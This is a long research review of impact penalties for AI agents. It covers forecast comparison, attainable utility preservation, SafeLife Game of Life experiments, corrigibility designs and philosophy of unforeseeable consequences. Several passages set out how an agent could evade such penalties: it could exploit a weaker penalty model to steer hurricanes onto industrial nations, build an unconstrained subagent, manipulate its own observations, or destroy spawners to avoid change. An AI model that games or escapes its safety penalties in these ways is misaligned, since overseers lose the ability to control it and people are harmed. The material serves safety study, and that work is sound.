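An agent can aim a hurricane only if it expects different actions to have different results. If the penalty uses the same forecasts and includes where hurricanes land, it counts that difference. A more capable agent can aim better but also gets a higher penalty, like the agent that could predict the voter's response to breakfast. Storms too far ahead for the agent to aim add nothing to the penalty, but the agent can't use them as weapons.

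The loophole exists if the penalty relies on a weaker model than the agent uses for planning, or if the designer's variables leave out what the agent changes. Suppose a season has about 15 hurricanes, with a 5% chance that three or more hit industrial nations, and the agent has a plan that would raise this chance to 90%.

| Forecast | Model used for planning | Weaker model used for the penalty |
|---|---|---|
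| Hurricanes in the season, with or without aiming | 15 | 15 |
| Chance that three or more hit industrial nations, with normal cooling | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that three or more hit industrial nations, with aiming | 90% | 5% |

If the penalty uses the planning model and includes landfalls, the difference between the forecasts is 0.85. If it measures only the number of hurricanes, or uses the weaker model, the difference is 0. If normal cooling scores 0.9 on the task and the attack scores 1.0, the agent in the first case cools the building normally at any penalty weight above about 0.12. In the other two cases, it prefers the attack at every weight.

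Designers could create this mismatch deliberately by following Krakovna's suggestion to measure impact with a weak model. They could also create it by accident, for instance by fixing the penalty's model before release while the agent keeps learning, or by letting the agent consult an outside weather simulator. An AI weather model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect would be a particularly bad choice for the penalty, because it could miss effects of a tiny push that a better model would predict.

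Better variables would solve the problem in Filan's example, but an agent searching for high-scoring plans will tend to find whatever the list of variables omits. If the designer lists landfalls by country, the agent could move a storm from one city to another in the same country. A long list makes such gaps harder to find, but some may remain.

Even with a good model and good variables, a penalty can miss steering if it is calculated for one push at a time. Suppose the agent needs 500 pushes to raise the attack's chance of success by 0.85. On average, each push adds only 0.0017 if the agent then does nothing more. A rule that ignored differences below 0.01 could leave every push unpenalized. Adding up the differences would reveal the plan if the estimates were exact. But two ensembles of 5,000 runs differ by about 0.008 by chance, so the total would also be large for 500 harmless acts. As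 with the 1,000 close decisions, the agent would have to forecast the whole plan at once, including its later corrections. In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, no forecast could trace the path for 100 loops, but anyone who knew about the controller could predict that the path would probably stay in one lobe.

### Limiting the agent's model or detecting its aims

One remedy is to limit what the agent can model. If the limit applies only to the penalty, it creates the mismatch in the table. If it applies to planning too, the agent can no longer aim hurricanes, but it becomes worse at foreseeing ordinary side effects, as Lindner and colleagues warned.

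Limiting the agent's data would interfere less with its work. A data-centre controller needs the local temperature and perhaps tomorrow's forecast, but not hourly readings from a million points over the Atlantic. Without those readings, it couldn't work out which small action would steer a hurricane, even if it understood the physics perfectly. This limit would not work for an agent whose job is to forecast storms, or for one that can get the data elsewhere.

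Filan is most interested in transparency techniques, which are methods for working out what a system is computing. He would use them to detect when a system is deliberately optimizing for something it should not care about, such as which people will exist in the distant future. Inspectors would look for the aim itself, so they would not have to predict whether the plan would work. They could also excuse accidental butterfly effects while still penalizing deliberate ones.

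Filan acknowledges that the method might require several philosophical advances, including better accounts of what optimization is and what makes a thought refer to a particular thing. The hurricane case adds a difficulty, because the agent attacks industrial nations only as a means of getting a cool data centre. Inspectors who checked only its final goal would find nothing wrong, so they would also have to examine its plans.

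A cruder test would avoid these philosophical questions. Designers could randomly vary details that should not matter to the task, such as the exact second at which each fan starts. An agent that was only cooling the building would do about as well as before, while one that was using the timing of its fans to steer hurricanes would no longer be able to steer them. Ott and colleagues' results suggest that the random variation would have to be large enough compared with the agent's pushes, since weak noise did not break their control. The test would also miss an agent that steered through choices its task depends on, because designers could not randomize those without disrupting the task.

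## Whether attainable-utility penalties escape the objection

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in an agent's abilities, and being able to steer hurricanes with fans is an unusual ability. AUP has two defences against chaos, the first of which it shares with the comparison of forecasts.

That first defence is averaging. Take one auxiliary goal, and let V(w) be how well the agent could achieve it from world w, on a scale from 0 to 1. If W_a is the world after the action and W_∅ is the world after the null action, then

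|E[V(W_a)] − E[V(W_∅)]| ≤ E|V(W_a) − V(W_∅)|

where E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of. AUP uses the left-hand side, which averages first and then subtracts. The right-hand side is the average gap between the two worlds, and chaos can make it large. Suppose the goal is to hold a picnic on a certain day next month, which is possible only if the day is dry, and the chance of that is 0.5. An ordinary act reshuffles the weather, so half the time the picnic is possible in one world and impossible in the other. The right-hand side is 0.5, while the left-hand side is 0.5 − 0.5, or 0.

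If the agent learned to predict what its waste heat does to next month's weather, averaging would stop helping. The second defence would still work, because an agent can achieve many goals from very different states. If the goal is a picnic on any dry day next month, V is close to 1 in nearly every world the weather could produce. Both sides are then close to 0, even for an agent that predicts the weather perfectly. Comparing daily forecasts would show a huge change in the same case. How widely this defence applies depends on which auxiliary goals the designer picks.

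### Random goals and air molecules

Krakovna objected that random goals would mostly reward arrangements of air molecules. Turner's main reply was that such goals would still reflect changes in power. A small model shows how both can be right.

Suppose an auxiliary goal gives every exact state of a room a random score between 0 and 1. The agent has ten possible courses of action. It cannot predict how the air will move, so each course could end in any of a million exact states. The average of a million random scores typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.0003. The goal's attainable utility is the highest of the ten averages.

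| Act | Courses of action available afterwards | Typical change in attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Walk past the vase | 10 | 0.0002 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 0.0002 |
| Gain a lot of power | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

In this model, walking past the vase and breaking it get the same penalty, as Krakovna argues, because both replace one set of exact states with another. No weight on the penalty can separate them, so this is saturation again, even though the penalties are tiny. Gaining power does get a larger penalty, as Turner argues, because the best of 1,000 averages is usually higher than the best of ten.

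Turner's other answer was to score what the agent observes. In one example, somebody paints part of a wall yellow and the agent cannot remove the paint. Under relative reachability, this may count as a serious loss, because many states of the room are now out of reach. A random goal that scores the pixels in the agent's camera might give yellow a low score, but the agent can look at another part of the room, so the goal is about as attainable as before.

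This keeps molecules out of the penalty, but other trivial details can still count. Krakovna pointed out that a random goal might score a green vase and a blue vase differently. Replacing one with the other could then count as impact, unless the agent's description of the world already treated the two colours as the same. She concluded that the measure depends on how finely one describes the world unless the goals ignore every difference that people do not care about. Filan argued more generally that a set of auxiliary goals works as a description of the world, and that if it is too unlike the human one, the penalty will either rule out all realistic action or allow the harm it should prevent.

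Observations can also leave out things that matter. A commenter gave the example of playing the board game Go online against a friend. If the agent secretly replaces the friend with a program and leaves the friend's name on the screen, it can no longer beat the friend. But a goal based only on what is on the screen is at least as attainable as before. Turner answered that this goal never depended on who the opponent was, so nothing relevant to it had changed. That answer is consistent, but it means the designer has to think of including the opponent's identity in the goal.

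Turner also recognized that an agent might arrange its own observations so that every auxiliary goal stayed attainable whatever happened in the outside world. Turner proposed penalizing any step that does not itself advance the agent's main task, and thought this would work if the designer divided the agent's behaviour into small enough steps, but did not prove it.

### Staying switched on as the only goal

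If power is what matters, a designer could try to measure it with a single auxiliary goal. Turner suggested one that has a value of 1 while the agent stays switched on and 0 otherwise. Krakovna agreed that her objection about air molecules does not apply to this goal, because it is not randomly chosen.

Chaos does little harm to attainable-utility penalties. Almost anything the agent does might eventually affect whether somebody switches it off, but only foreseeable effects change the average. Shah noted that many ordinary acts would have a small foreseeable effect on whether the agent is switched off. Turner thought this could be useful, because the agent would avoid acts that its operators might dislike.

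However, the goal is a poor guide to side effects, because a robot can stay on just as well in a room with a broken vase. It is also a poor measure of power once the agent is likely to stay on. If that chance is already 0.95, more money or computing power can raise it by at most 0.05.

Turner later worried that an agent could manipulate this measure, and proposed using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal instead. An agent seeks power to get better at its task, so penalizing that improvement should remove its motive for seeking power. A critic objected that this version cannot prevent side effects even in principle. The objection seems right for the vase, since breaking it doesn't change how well a robot can cross the room.

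### Goals that depend on a chaotic outcome

Some auxiliary goals depend directly on the weather. Suppose one such goal is for a certain city to be dry on 1 September, and the agent is deciding whether to run a fan. The fan's effect on the penalty depends on what the agent can predict and how much time it has left.

| The agent's position | Attainable utility after running the fan | Attainable utility after doing nothing | Change |
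|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot predict the fan's effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Can predict it and can correct it later | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Can predict it and cannot correct it later | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the averages are equal. In the third row, the agent knows that the fan will probably bring rain, and no later push would have time to grow, so the penalty rises sharply.

The second row is the most worrying. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal if it did whatever was best for that goal from the next step on. Running the fan now would bring rain, but a later adjustment could bring back the dry weather, so the goal is as attainable as before. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for any push it could still reverse, even if it does not intend to. A comparison of forecasts would detect the rain as soon as the agent planned it.

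AUP does penalize an act that gives the agent this steering ability. If subscribing to detailed weather data raises the attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9, AUP penalizes the change of 0.4. But if the data arrives whatever the agent does, the agent would have the same ability after the null action, so there is no penalty.

One goal that depends on a chaotic outcome interferes little with the agent's ordinary work. Among 30 goals, the number Turner and colleagues normally used, a change of 0.8 in one of them adds about 0.03 to the mean. In the earlier example, breaking a vase changed the mean by 0.27. If nearly all 30 goals depended on separate chaotic outcomes, though, running a fan could change the mean by almost 0.8, and the penalty would saturate. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing goals with some slack, such as a dry day sometime in September.

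### Whose abilities count

Turner asked what AUP would do in chaotic cases, such as Filan's example of aimed hurricanes, if the only auxiliary goal were staying switched on. The answer depends on whose abilities the penalty measures, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Ability | After doing nothing or cooling normally | After aiming the hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay switched on | 0.99 | 0.99 |
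| The agent can keep its servers cool | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| People on the coast can keep their homes and jobs | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The attack has no penalty when only the first goal is used, and the mean change is 0.01 when the first two are used. If the attack scores 1.0 on the task and normal cooling scores 0.9, the penalty weight has to exceed 10 to prevent the attack in the second case. A penalty on the change in people's abilities would prevent it at any weight above 0.2.

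The agent's abilities can sometimes stand in for people's. If an auxiliary goal is to have a certain port working, the attack makes that goal much harder for the agent too, because it would have to rebuild the port. AUP protects vases in the same way. The substitution fails when the agent and the people need different things. An ice age would ruin farmers but might barely affect a machine with its own power supply.

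Measuring people's abilities directly brings other problems. Shah objected that an AI that avoided changing what people can achieve would never help them do anything. Counting only losses would answer this, but the designer would still need to know which abilities people care about. The penalty would also have to pick people out by a general description, such as "whoever lives on the coast". If it referred to particular future individuals, almost any act would eventually change which people existed, and the penalty would be near its maximum for almost everything the AI did.

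*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of AUP and the future-tasks method, that the options they protect are the agent's own. Its alternative first rules out actions that do unacceptable harm to the people or other recipients affected, then lets the agent pursue its own objective among the remaining actions. This rightly protects those affected rather than the agent's options, but the designer has to define harm, which a penalty on impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

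### Agents that build other agents

Armstrong found another weakness in measuring the abilities of one particular agent. An agent with an AUP penalty could build a second agent that has no penalty and does not take orders from the first. The second agent might become very powerful while the first agent's abilities stayed about the same. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Armstrong argues that in many circumstances neither building the second agent nor what follows would trigger the penalty.

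Armstrong's result depends on whether the penalty is for losing abilities or gaining them. An agent can't get around a penalty for losing an ability by building a second agent, but it can badly undermine a penalty for gaining one that way. AUP penalizes both kinds of change, so only its protection against losses remains intact. This is a serious weakness, because penalizing gains was what discouraged AUP agents from acquiring resources or resisting shutdown.

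Turner had originally taken the opposite view, that creating a powerful successor would have about as much impact as being one. This holds if the first agent controls the second, since the second agent's abilities then count as the first's. Naiff and Goel note that the objection therefore works only if the second agent is outside the first one's control by the time it acts and building it escapes the penalty. They report that these conditions are easy to meet. One reviewer of Armstrong's argument was less sure, because the second agent may have to keep cancelling its effects on the first agent's abilities, and it is unclear how much this would limit it.

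AUP can miss power that the agent has given away. Comparing forecasts avoids this weakness because it compares outcomes in the world, whichever agent causes them. If a powerful second agent would foreseeably change the economy, the forecasts with and without the first agent would differ. But forecasts of large-scale variables can miss an ability that the agent has not used, such as a copied key.

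### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP in a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The fourth objective uses what Nayebi calls a belief-based extension of AUP, for agents that cannot observe the whole state of the world:

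R = (1/k) Σ_i |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|

S is the state of the world, b is the agent's belief about it before acting, and b′ is its belief afterwards. Each of the k auxiliary functions u_i gives a state a score between 0 and 1.

This formula keeps the averaging but drops the calculation of what the agent could achieve if it tried, so it is closer to comparing forecasts than to the original AUP. If an act predictably moved rain from Tuesday to Wednesday, a function that scored whether Tuesday was dry would raise the penalty. A designer could restore some of AUP's second defence by choosing functions that score abilities. Nayebi does this for the off switch, with a function that is 1 if the agent would shut down when a person told it to. Unlike the goal of staying switched on, that function measures something people can do.

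The formula also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world as it is, so it compares the agent's new belief with its present one. But weather changes and conveyor belts move even when the agent does nothing. Unless the designer changed the baseline, an agent could lower its penalty by preventing such changes, as the agent that took the sushi off the belt did.

Nayebi proves that in a simplified one-round game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, keep the off switch working and tell the truth. A second proof limits the probability of failure over many rounds when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. Nayebi deals with Armstrong's objection by requiring every agent that the first one creates to inherit the same five objectives. This rule is sensible, but somebody has to enforce it. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an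 arbitrary modified agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. One remaining problem Nayebi lists is extending the impact measure from chats of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to agents that use tools for hours.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, departs further from the original method by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. An action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. Scores for honesty or harm are unlikely to depend on air molecules, so chaos should rarely saturate this penalty. But the protection now depends on the overseers' judgment of what matters, much as Filan expected, and the penalty can miss effects they fail to foresee.

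Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games with moral choices. Five overseers, each a smaller language model, judged the actions of a stronger one. In one game, the stronger model committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% without a penalty and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% with no measurable loss of reward, which averaged 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5. In a separate test on software tasks, weaker models also kept a stronger agent's rate of harmful changes close to the chosen targets.

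The weight of the penalty changes after every step, according to the rule

μ_new = μ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. In the games η was 0.1. With a target of 5%, a harm of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel the effect of one violation. This suits frequent, small harms. For an agent that might cause an ice age, the weight would fall throughout the quiet years beforehand and rise only once the damage was visible. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

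## Experiments in a chaotic cellular automaton

Armstrong had doubts about using Conway's Game of Life to test impact penalties, but Wainwright and Eckersley, at the non-profit Partnership on AI, later built such a test and described it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Until then, researchers had tested side-effect penalties mostly in tiny hand-made grids where nothing unpredictable happened.

### The game

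The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours. All other cells stay as they are. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, while a row of three alternates between horizontal and vertical. Other patterns travel across the grid or keep changing for a long time before settling. Adding a single live cell can destroy a pattern or make it spread.

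SafeLife adds an agent that can move around the grid and create or destroy live cells next to it. Depending on the level, it earns three points for each live cell it adds in a blue goal area or one point for each red cell it removes. It then leaves through an exit. Green patterns are worth no points, and the test is whether the agent leaves them alone. Cells in the eight squares around the agent cannot die or come alive, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

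Some levels also contain spawners, which keep creating yellow cells at random. Yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance, but green ones usually do not.

The test boards are 26 by 26 squares and wrap around at the edges, so a disturbance could in principle reach every square within 13 steps. But many patterns are stable, and the designers walled in the spawners on some levels. A wall in every third square around a region is enough to stop patterns from growing out of it. An agent can therefore disturb a chaotic region without affecting the green cells elsewhere. The butterfly-effect objection concerns a harder case, in which disturbances eventually reach almost everything.

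### Scoring side effects

The side-effect score must reflect the loss of a green pattern but not the constant changes in yellow cells. After the agent finishes at step t, the program runs the board for another 1,000 steps without the agent and records every state. It then runs the original board for t steps with no agent and records the next 1,000 states. For each run, it calculates the share of recorded states in which each square held each type of cell. This gives two maps of average density, one with the agent's actions and one without.

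The score for each cell type is the earth-mover distance between its two maps. This is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, as if density were soil. Moving one unit of density costs

tanh(d/5)

where d is the number of squares it travels, counting horizontal and vertical moves. Moving it one square costs 0.20 and moving it five squares costs 0.76. The cost never exceeds 1, which is also the cost of adding or removing a unit. Nudging a pattern therefore scores much lower than destroying it.

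For example, suppose six squares in a row flicker at random, each alive about half the time. The agent walks through them, and they keep flickering, but in a different sequence.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At one moment, without the agent | alive | dead | alive | alive | dead | dead |
| At the same moment, with the agent | dead | alive | alive | dead | dead | alive |
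| Share of 1,000 steps alive, without the agent | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Share of 1,000 steps alive, with the agent | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

A cell-by-cell count at that moment gives four differences. The count would also be four if the agent had instead destroyed a stable block of four green cells, so this measure does not distinguish the two acts. The earth-mover distance, by contrast, is about 0.01 for the flickering squares and 4 for the block.

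Real levels are noisier than this. Wainwright and Eckersley found that two runs of the same random board without an agent typically differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. That would be about 0.3 for the six squares, still far below 4.

The score compares distributions, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, but estimates them by averaging one run over time instead of asking the agent for a forecast. This works well where the board keeps changing. But if a disturbed pattern settles into one of several permanent shapes, the score depends on which one, even if nobody could have predicted it. The score is therefore closer to a measure of outcomes on boards without spawners.

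To compare boards of different sizes, researchers divide the score by the number of green cells there would have been without the agent. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives the example of an agent that places a cell next to a green pattern, killing four of the board's seven green cells. Its score is 4/7, or about 0.57. Destroying every green cell gives a score of 1, and an agent that makes green cells multiply can score higher.

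### A direct penalty on change

Wainwright and Eckersley trained small neural networks by trial and error, using a standard method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Some of these agents lost a fixed amount of reward for each cell that changed from its starting state and regained it if the cell changed back. The researchers chose this penalty because it was easy to calculate, but they expected it to do badly on boards that change by themselves.

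Under the rules on Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* benchmark page, agents may not train on the side-effect score, and any penalty must apply to every type of cell. A designer therefore cannot pass the test by telling the agent that green cells matter, which would amount to supplying human values.

The table gives average results over 100 test levels for each task. Damage is the side-effect score as a share of its maximum.

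| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Share of reward earned | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Build patterns, static board | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Remove patterns, static board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Remove patterns, static board | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
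| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On static boards, the penalty prevented 30–40% of the green damage and reduced reward modestly. On boards with spawners, a penalty of 0.5 hardly protected the green cells and increased the damage to yellow ones tenfold. Wainwright and Eckersley explain in *Introducing SafeLife* (2019) that the agents quickly destroyed the spawners because every new yellow cell would have added to their penalty. This resembles Arbital's imagined weather-control system on a small scale, although these agents were preventing changes they had not caused. With a penalty of 1.5, the agents did almost nothing.

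The yellow column also shows that the score works as intended. Agents without a penalty scored 0.09, about what chance alone produces. A cell-by-cell comparison would probably have shown a large difference in the yellow region whether or not the spawners had survived.

The penalty did even more harm in a third task, in which the agent only had to reach the exit through fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones. Agents without a penalty finished 64% of the time. A penalty of 0.1 cut this to 6.7%, and damage to green patterns rose from 0.62 to 0.65. The constantly changing penalty obscured the reward for finding the exit. Leaving also took the agent to a new level with new penalties, so it had a reason to stay.

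A later version of the benchmark combines reward, speed and safety into one number:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × side effects

Reward and side effects are measured as fractions between 0 and 1, and an agent that does nothing scores 0. An agent that takes all 1,000 steps to earn half the reward scores below zero if it disrupts more than about 19% of the existing patterns. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a test of many penalty sizes on the building task with spawners. Every agent scored below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. Practised human players can score in the low to mid 90s.

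### Attainable utility on the same boards

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife. A SafeLife level has billions of states, far too many to score one by one as in the earlier grids, so the researchers needed an auxiliary goal that an agent could learn from its observations.

They first had an agent take 100,000 random steps and used the resulting images of the board to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each image to a single number, which the researchers made the auxiliary goal. They spent a million steps training a second network to predict how much of that number the agent could obtain after each action. They then trained the agent on its real task for 3.9 million steps, without instructing it to protect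 green cells. During this training they penalized changes in the second network's prediction, gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

For comparison, they trained agents with no penalty using two standard methods, PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN). They also tested a penalty on change from the starting state, much like Wainwright and Eckersley's. Finally, they tested a simpler version of AUP whose goal was a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken image. The table compares AUP and the change penalty with PPO.

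| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | Result with the change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy static board | Higher than PPO's | 28% of PPO's | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns, easy static board | About the same as PPO's | About 75% of PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns, static board with more green | Lower than PPO's | 63% of PPO's | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
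| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

AUP did worst on the static board with more green patterns, where it earned less than either kind of agent without a penalty. It took about 780 steps to finish a level, compared with 472 for PPO. The change penalty had an advantage on static boards, because the agent caused every change to a green cell there and each change counted directly towards the penalty.

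With spawners, the change penalty failed and AUP clearly beat PPO, as one would expect if AUP's averages are insensitive to unpredictable change. But the study did not isolate that effect. In a post also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner listed as an open question why AUP did so much better on this task than on the seemingly easier removal task.

The random-pixel goal is relevant to Krakovna's worry that random goals would mostly reward irrelevant details. It barely reduced side effects in the static tasks, but in tasks with spawners it cut them by 48% and earned as much reward as the main version of AUP, so random yellow cells did not stop the penalty from working. However, a SafeLife board has only a few types of cell and far less irrelevant detail than a real room.

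Other results make it harder to say why AUP worked. In the small grids, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife a single goal did better than four or eight. Compressing the image to more than one number also tended to make side effects worse. Turner and colleagues suggest that the more complicated goals were too hard to learn. They also noticed that AUP agents learned their tasks faster than PPO agents once the penalty began, and suspected that the penalty was helping them learn. If so, some of the improvement may have had little to do with measuring impact.

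Raising the weight's final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Some weights allowed the agent to work while causing less damage, unlike in the saturated data-centre example.

How much AUP reduces side effects is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, AUP caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. In the main comparison, the researchers trained and tested each agent on the same eight levels, and results varied a lot between sets of levels. When they used a new level for every episode, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO at every setting they tried.

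The anonymous NeurIPS reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) were mostly favourable, but one reviewer said the study should count only as a proof of concept. Another noted that several of the main results overlapped considerably, and asked what a lower side-effect score would mean in a more realistic setting. A third doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical elsewhere. In a real factory, for instance, 100,000 random actions could do much of the damage that the penalty was meant to prevent.

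These experiments also could not reveal the failure that begins when an agent learns more physics, because the spawners are random and no amount of learning would let an agent predict the individual yellow cells. The agents did not steer chaos deliberately either. The Game of Life can carry out any computation on an unlimited grid, so a very capable player might set off distant changes with a few well-placed cells. But one of Wainwright and Eckersley's building agents had learned only to place stable two-by-two blocks.

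A more capable agent might also have gained abilities that Turner and colleagues' penalty didn't reflect, because the network that calculated the penalty stopped learning before the agent began training on its real task.

### Later work on side effects

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright used SafeLife's step-by-step change penalty indirectly. They first trained a "safe agent" whose only aim was to avoid that penalty. A second agent then learned the real task and was penalized when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. In one version, this second penalty had a fixed upper limit, so a constantly changing board could not make it grow indefinitely.

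The difference was clearest when agents had to remove red cells from boards that changed by themselves. Agents with the direct penalty caused few side effects, but only because they did very little, and they failed at the task. The SARL agents learned the task, even when the safe agent had trained only on a different task on static boards. The two methods performed more similarly on the other tasks. Miret and colleagues reported the runs they judged to have the best balance of reward and safety, so typical results may be worse. SARL also depends on the original penalty not being saturated, because the safe agent would then have nothing to learn.

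Burden and colleagues tested whether longer training alone would make agents safer. They trained PPO and DQN agents without a side-effect penalty and evaluated them on static boards after 5 million and 30 million steps. The DQN agents' average reward rose from 0.27 to 0.50 of the maximum, while their side-effect score hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.25. The PPO agents' reward rose only from 0.66 to 0.70, but their side-effect score fell from 0.32 to 0.24. PPO agents did the most damage in episodes where they earned a middling reward. Burden and colleagues suspect that the agent only partly knew what to do in those episodes, and suggest that agents should be more cautious when they are unsure.

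*All's Well That Ends Well*, a later paper that used simpler grids, introduces "distance-impact penalties", whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. An agent that moves a chair and puts it back would therefore end with no penalty for the chair. This helps with temporary disturbances, but the penalty still requires a measure of distance between states, and chaos could push that measure to its maximum.

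*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which became a chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, treats the problem as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after it has started to act. In the experiments, the agent learned the objective at the tenth step, and its score depended on how well it could still achieve that objective. The researchers tested AUP this way in two small grid worlds because SafeLife was far too large for the methods they used to calculate the results. Turner says in the thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that his work offers no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

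By 2026 researchers were testing for side effects in much more capable systems, sometimes in the old environments. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), agents built on language models worked out hidden safety rules from warnings that only indicated danger. In a grid where a box blocked the way, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote down that pushing the box from the north was dangerous and pushing it from the west was safe. It later added that a two-step detour was always worth taking if it eliminated the warnings. The agent learned about side effects from this feedback, without using a general measure of impact.

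*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, checks for listed side effects such as spills, contact with protected objects, and movement of things that are not part of the task. Such a list can avoid saturation only because its designers decided in advance which changes matter.

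## Moral philosophy on consequences nobody can foresee

Moral philosophers have long asked whether people should take account of effects they cannot foresee. Recent versions of the debate usually start with births instead of weather. An identity-affecting action is one that changes which people come to exist. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) give the example of driving to the supermarket to buy milk. The drive slightly delays or speeds up other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg. The child will do things that a different child would not have done, including delaying other people, so the number of changed births grows over time.

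A single drive may not be enough to alter a conception. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably done so if it affects the timing of 700,000 days of people's lives. This estimate seems cautious, because they assume that people have one child each on average. A life of 80 years has about 29,000 days, so disturbing that many days should alter about one conception.

They also call chaos theory a "red herring" in this debate. Sensitivity to small changes is not unique to chaotic systems, and chaotic systems often keep a stable large-scale pattern. The argument about births relies only on facts about traffic and reproductive biology.

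When an action changes who will be born, it is hard to say whom it harms. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, and people two centuries later have worse lives than people would have had if the country had conserved those resources. The policy also changed who met whom and when, so those particular people would never have existed under conservation. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. A forecast of average living standards would show the loss, because it does not depend on who the people are.

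### Lenman's objection and the appeal to expected value

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used unforeseeable effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. In a case like Lenman's, someone many centuries ago saves a pregnant woman's life, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act could have distant consequences as important as these, and they are likely to outweigh everything the person acting could foresee. Lenman argued that if consequentialism is true, people have no idea what they ought to do. He thought a moral theory should give better guidance, and that people should ordinarily leave unforeseeable effects out of their moral thinking.

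One might hope that distant effects fade like ripples on a pond, as the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested. But Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that the number of changed identities grows with each generation. She also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will end up cancelling out. Suppose an act has n unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the rest. The typical size of the total is

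E|S_n| ≈ √(2n/π)

where S_n is the sum of the n effects. With 10,000 effects, the total is typically about 80 units away from zero. If helping an old lady across the road is worth one unit in itself, the chance that helping her turns out better than not helping is only about 50.4%.

The usual reply is to judge acts by their expected value, the probability-weighted average of the value of their possible consequences. The unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they average zero, and helping still has an expected value one unit higher. A person therefore has a reason to help even with little idea whether the world will turn out better.

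Greaves's explanation of why the effects average zero also shows what a comparison of forecasts leaves out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a murderous dictator comes to power in a certain country next century, whether or not someone helps the old lady today. If the future in which she is helped and the future in which she isn't are effectively independent, there are four possibilities.

| If someone helps her | If nobody helps her | Probability |
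|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Dictator | 0.09 |
| Dictator | No dictator | 0.21 |
| No dictator | Dictator | 0.21 |
| No dictator | No dictator | 0.49 |

In the two middle rows, which have a combined probability of 0.42, helping changes whether there is a dictator. But the forecast probability of a dictator is 0.30 with or without help, because the two rows are equally likely. A penalty on differences between outcomes adds the two rows' probabilities, while a penalty on differences between forecasts subtracts one from the other.

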